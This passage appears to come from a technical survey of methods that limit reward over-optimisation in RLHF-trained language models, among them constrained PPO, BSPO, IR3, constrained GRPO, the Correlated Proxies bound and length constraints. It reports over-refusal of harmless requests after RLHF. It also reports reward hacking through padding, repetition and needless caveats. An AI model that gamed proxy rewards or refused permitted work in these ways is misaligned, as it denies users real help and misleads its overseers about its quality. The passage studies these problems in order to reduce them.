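Finding the proxy points took ten training runs before the constrained run could start, each lasting eight to ten hours on one GPU. Moskovitz and colleagues also gave ordinary PPO ten runs to tune its weights, so the comparison is fair, but the constrained method still needs the search it was supposed to replace. They therefore also tried adjusting the targets within a single run. A search algorithm proposes a pair of targets, the model trains until it reaches them or runs out of time, and the algorithm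 uses the gold score at that point to choose the next pair. This took 256,000 training steps in total, compared with about 1.4 million for the ten runs plus the constrained one, and still gave strong results.

The search sometimes settled on a local peak. It started near the initial model's scores, and good targets happened to be nearby. It also beat tuned PPO with three proxies, but the third was BLEU, a word-overlap score that the paper lists among the six parts of the gold evaluation. Like the simpler primal-dual methods, the approach guarantees convergence only for the average of the policies, not the last one.

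Holding H at its proxy point doesn't determine J. In the example with policies A (J = 10, H = 0), B (J = 10, H = 2) and C (J = 4, H = 9), suppose the gold evaluation peaked at B, so that θ = 2. An agent that follows A on seven runs out of nine and C on the other two also has H = 2, but its true return is only 8.67. The method relies on closeness to the initial model to favour policies with high J among those with the same H.

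### Staying where the proxy is reliable

Dai and colleagues object that KL penalties and constrained RLHF both keep the model near its starting point, whether or not the proxy is reliable further away. They collected responses from throughout an RLHF run, paired each with the initial model's response to the same prompt, and checked whether the proxy and a gold model scored the same one higher. The two agreed 75.9 per cent of the time when the response contained only tokens that the proxy's training data made possible in that context, and 58.1 per cent of the time otherwise, which is not much better than chance. Responses of the second kind became more common as training went on.

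Dai and colleagues' method, BSPO, learns the distribution of next tokens in the proxy's training data and gives any token outside it the lowest possible Q-value. All other tokens keep their ordinary Q-values, so the policy can differ greatly from the initial one as long as it chooses tokens within the distribution. They prove that the policy converges to the best one that stays within the distribution, and in their experiments BSPO prevented over-optimisation better than the baselines.

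"Best" here means best according to the proxy, which still disagreed with the gold model on about a quarter of the familiar comparisons. BSPO doesn't set a minimum for J either. Its theory also requires some tokens to have a probability of exactly zero, but a neural network gives every token at least a tiny probability, so in practice someone has to choose a cut-off.

### A ceiling on known hacks

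A developer who can recognise a particular kind of hacking can limit it directly, without a measure of overall quality. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*, do this for a model that has already been through RLHF:

1. Train a network to tell the model's responses from those of the model before RLHF. Its score estimates what RLHF taught the model to pursue.
2. Split the score into a sum of features, using a sparse autoencoder, which represents each response with a few active features out of many.
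3. Take 100 to 500 responses that people have labelled as hacked. Flag every feature that adds to their scores and does so by at least two standard deviations more than usual.
4. Retrain the model to maximise the unflagged part of the score, while the average contribution of the flagged part stays below a ceiling.

The ceiling on the flagged features is 10 to 20 per cent of their original contribution, and a standard multiplier update enforces it. For responses that were too long, the flagged features represented padding, repetition and needless caveats. The table compares the ceiling with a fixed penalty on the same features.

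| Measure | After ordinary RLHF | Fixed penalty | Ceiling with a multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold reward | 3.52 | 4.38 | 4.35 |
| Proxy reward minus gold reward | 1.86 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Responses both longer and worse than an alternative | 42% | 16% | 15% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 23.4% | 8.2% | 8.8% |

Both methods helped a great deal and performed about equally well, so the improvement comes from identifying the right features rather than from the multiplier. The multiplier saves the developer from tuning the penalty, but someone still has to choose the ceiling.

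Beigi and colleagues write that the method guarantees hacking will stay below the ceiling once training converges. The guarantee covers only the flagged features, so a model can satisfy the constraint while using a new hack that no one has labelled.

*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) limits how often an unwanted behaviour happens. Each response gets a score of 1 if it shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't, so the average score is the rate of the behaviour. A limit of 0.01 means at most 1 per cent of responses may show it, and a limit like this is much easier to choose than a weight. The same form can express J ≥ b if wrong answers are counted as the unwanted behaviour.

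### How normalisation distorts the multiplier

Their method builds on GRPO, a popular way of training language models without a value network. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt and computes each response's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from its reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. This normalization works well with one reward, but it interferes with a Lagrange multiplier.

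Suppose the task reward T and the cost C are independent, and each is 0 or 1 with a variance of 0.25. The obvious approach is to add them up first, as S = T − αC, and then normalise. The standard deviation of S is

σ = √( 0.25 + 0.25α² )

and dividing by it gives the task reward a weight of 1/σ and the cost a weight of α/σ.

| α | σ | Weight on the task reward | Weight on the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
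| 1 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 1.12 | 0.89 | 1.79 |

Doubling α raises the weight on the cost by only 26 per cent and lowers the weight on the task reward by 37 per cent. The weight on the cost never exceeds 2, however large α becomes.

Within this group the cost still counts twice as much as the task reward when α is 2, as it should. But every group has its own standard deviation. On a hard prompt where every response fails, T is always 0, so S = −αC and σ = 0.5α. The weight on the cost is then 2 for any multiplier α, whether 0.01 or 100.

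This would explain what Girgis and colleagues saw in a small grid world, where an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding lava. When they added the rewards first, a fixed weight of just 0.01 on lava nearly eliminated visits to it. With learned multipliers and a limit of 1 per cent, the agent again avoided lava almost completely from early in training. It didn't use the 1 per cent it was allowed, and it reached the goal less reliably.

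Girgis and colleagues normalise each reward separately and then combine the results. In the example, the task reward keeps a weight of 2 and the cost has a weight of 2α, so doubling α doubles the pressure to reduce the cost. The multiplier then has the effect the designer expects, but, as they acknowledge, the policy no longer maximises the original Lagrangian. Normalising the cost separately also gives rare violations more weight. If one response in 16 breaks a rule, the cost has a standard deviation of 0.24, so its weight is about 4α.

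They also trained a vision-language model with three billion parameters to plan a car's path. The limits allowed at most 1 per cent of plans to cause a collision, leave the drivable area or go the wrong way. On real scenes, the overall driving score was 0.774 with separate normalisation, 0.743 with the rewards added before normalisation, and 0.623 with the best fixed weights. The model had scored 0.651 before any reinforcement learning, so the fixed weights made it worse. PPO with multipliers scored 0.737 on these scenes but did slightly better than the new method on a harder, synthetic set. None of the GRPO versions met all the limits on the test scenes. The best one stayed in the drivable area 92.8 per cent of the time, below the 99 per cent target.

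### A bound that doesn't measure the true return

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proves that a policy can improve on the true objective J even if nobody measures it during training. The paper compares the policy with a base policy π₀, such as the language model before RLHF, and counts the result as reward hacking if J is below J(π₀). In effect, it sets b = J(π₀).

They assume that the proxy reward and the true reward have a positive correlation, c, over the states and actions that π₀ visits. The two rewards may disagree by any amount elsewhere. The assumption matches how people build proxies, since designers usually have typical behaviour in mind. In one of their examples, a few self-driving cars share a road with human drivers, and the proxy is the average speed of traffic. When people drive normally, higher speeds go with shorter journey times.

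The theorem also needs a measure of how far the new policy has moved. The χ² divergence is the average, over what π₀ does, of

( μ(s, a)/μ₀(s, a) − 1 )²

where μ and μ₀ are the occupancy measures of the new policy and the base policy. With returns multiplied by 1 − γ, and with σ_r and σ_h for the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards under π₀, the theorem states that

( J(π) − J(π₀) )/σ_r ≥ (1/c) [ ( H(π) − H(π₀) )/σ_h − √( (1 − c²)χ² ) ]

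for any policy that does only things π₀ sometimes does.

The proof starts by rescaling both rewards to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under π₀. The proxy reward is then c times the true reward plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with the true reward and has variance 1 − c². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a policy at divergence χ² can raise the average remainder by at most √((1 − c²)χ²). Any proxy gain beyond that must come from the true reward.

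Suppose c = 0.8 and training raises the proxy return by one standard deviation. If χ² is 1.5, the true return must have risen by at least 0.33 standard deviations. If χ² is 4, the bound is −0.25, so the true return may have fallen.

For example, in best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n responses to a prompt, and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy score. If the scores follow a normal distribution, χ² is n²/(2n − 1) − 1, and we can calculate how good the proxy has to be before the theorem guarantees any improvement.

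| n | Proxy gain, in standard deviations | √χ² | Correlation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.13 | 0.42 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 2.69 | 0.76 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 5.59 | 0.91 |

In the worst case, picking the best of 64 responses is safe only with an excellent proxy, though a poor one is enough for picking the better of two. If the true and proxy rewards were jointly normal, picking the response with the highest proxy reward would improve the true return however many responses there were to choose from.

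The bound still requires some true rewards to estimate c. But c depends only on the base policy, so a developer can estimate it once, before training starts. With a correlation near 0.8 and roughly normal rewards, 500 labelled responses would give a standard error of about 0.02. That is a tiny fraction of the labels a direct constraint would need.

In practice, Laidlaw and colleagues subtract a penalty for divergence from the proxy reward. The theorem indicates how large the penalty should be, and the penalty shrinks as c approaches 1. They use occupancy measures because a small change in actions can lead to very different states, as when a slight turn of the wheel takes a car off the road. For a language model that treats a whole response as one action, using occupancy measures makes no difference, since its responses don't affect which prompt comes next. The choice of χ² over KL still matters.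 If the probability of one response rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, that response adds about 0.05 to the KL divergence and about 1 to the χ² divergence, so the χ² penalty increases much more when a model concentrates on one strange answer.

In all four settings tested (traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and RLHF), optimising the proxy alone pushed the true return below the base policy's, while adding the occupancy penalty raised it above the base policy's. The χ² version often achieved a higher true return than the KL version and was less sensitive to the size of the penalty. That lower sensitivity matters a good deal to a developer who can't measure J and so can't tune the penalty by trial and error.

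Laidlaw and colleagues are sceptical of constrained reinforcement learning because they think it replaces the difficulty of designing a reward with that of choosing constraints and weights. This criticism mostly doesn't apply to a constraint on J itself, because there is only one level to choose and the multiplier sets the weight. Their bound is more practical when J is expensive to measure, but it protects only the base policy's level of J, which is low if that policy is poor.

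### Setting the weight with a few gold labels

A small set of gold labels can also be used to choose the weight on the proxy directly. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, do this without training the language model. The model writes several candidate answers, and a formula selects one by combining the model's own confidence with the proxy score. Wang et al. choose the two weights that give the highest average gold reward on 200 questions with known answers. Testing new weights takes moments because it only requires selecting again from the same candidates, with no training run.

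The model alone answered 63.4 per cent of multiple-choice science questions with pictures correctly. As the researchers made the proxy less accurate, calibration gave it less weight, and accuracy fell back towards that of the model alone. When the proxy was worse than guessing, its weight turned negative, which made its mistakes useful. On school mathematics, the researchers pooled the confidence scores of four small models. Accuracy rose from 44 to 66 per cent when one of the weaker models wrote the candidate answers, and from 81.5 to 84.3 per cent when the strongest wrote them. The latter result was about the same as that of an uncalibrated best-of-n method.

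Labels are easy to obtain in these tests because one answer key scores every candidate. Without a key, human raters might have to judge 40,000 responses, 200 for each of 200 questions. The method also maximises J on the calibration questions without requiring it to reach any particular level. A developer could still test the result against a baseline afterwards.

### Direct constraints on measured correctness

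The original constraint becomes practical again where a program can check the answer. Girgis and colleagues tested it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Their models had to keep answers as short as possible while getting a required share of them right, so H is negative length and J is measured correctness. Two more constraints required a valid format and a whole-number answer 99 per cent of the time. The table compares their method with GDPO, which also normalises each reward separately but doesn't learn multipliers.

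| Model size | Correctness required | Correctness on test problems | Average length in tokens | GDPO's correctness | GDPO's length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 75% | 71.2% | 293 | 62.9% | 297 |
| 3 billion | 90% | 80.2% | 350 | 77.0% | 330 |
| 7 billion | 95% | 88.7% | 257 | 76.8% | 127 |

The constraint's effect is clearest on the largest model. GDPO halved the length of its answers but lowered correctness by 12 percentage points. PPO with multipliers kept correctness slightly higher, at 89.1 per cent, with answers of 328 tokens. On the 3-billion-parameter model, however, the same method reached only 64.2 per cent with much longer answers, so the algorithm matters as well as the constraint.

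All the models met their required levels on the training problems but missed them on the test problems by between 4 and 10 points. Girgis and colleagues call this a small shift, but the middle model's shortfall seems too large for that description. A multiplier enforces J ≥ b only on the training prompts. They also had to choose a level that each model could reach. Because they included no model trained for correctness alone, the results don't show how much correctness the models gave up for brevity.

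In *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) had earlier applied a similar constraint to each question separately. Their method, PALU, gives every question a token limit and cuts off any response that exceeds it. The limit falls if the model got at least 80 per cent of its previous attempts at the question right, and otherwise returns to the maximum of 16,000 tokens. They used this rule instead of a Lagrange multiplier, which they thought would need too much tuning and respond too slowly.

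The size of each cut depends on how much correct answers vary in length. If the correct answers to a question took 2,000, 3,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens, the limit would fall by 4,000, the difference between the longest and the median. PALU trains the model only on correctness, and length matters only through the limit. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, it shortened answers by 65 per cent and raised accuracy by 15 per cent, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks. The constraint didn't lower accuracy here, apparently because the original model used so many unnecessary tokens.

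Two other papers use related constraints. *LACONIC* (2026) reverses the problem by maximising the task reward while a multiplier keeps the average length within a budget. This is easier to set up because a developer knows the budget in advance, but it doesn't keep correctness above any set level. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) applies constraints to individual examples in supervised training, where the model learns from fixed data instead of trial and error. In one task, a search model learns to favour shorter passages, but for every query it must score the correct passage above each wrong one by a set margin.

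All of these tests rely on an answer key, a labelled data set or a simple count. No published experiment appears to train a language model under a direct constraint on human judgements of its current responses. The closest is Chittepu and colleagues' work on harmlessness, which used a learned model as the judge.
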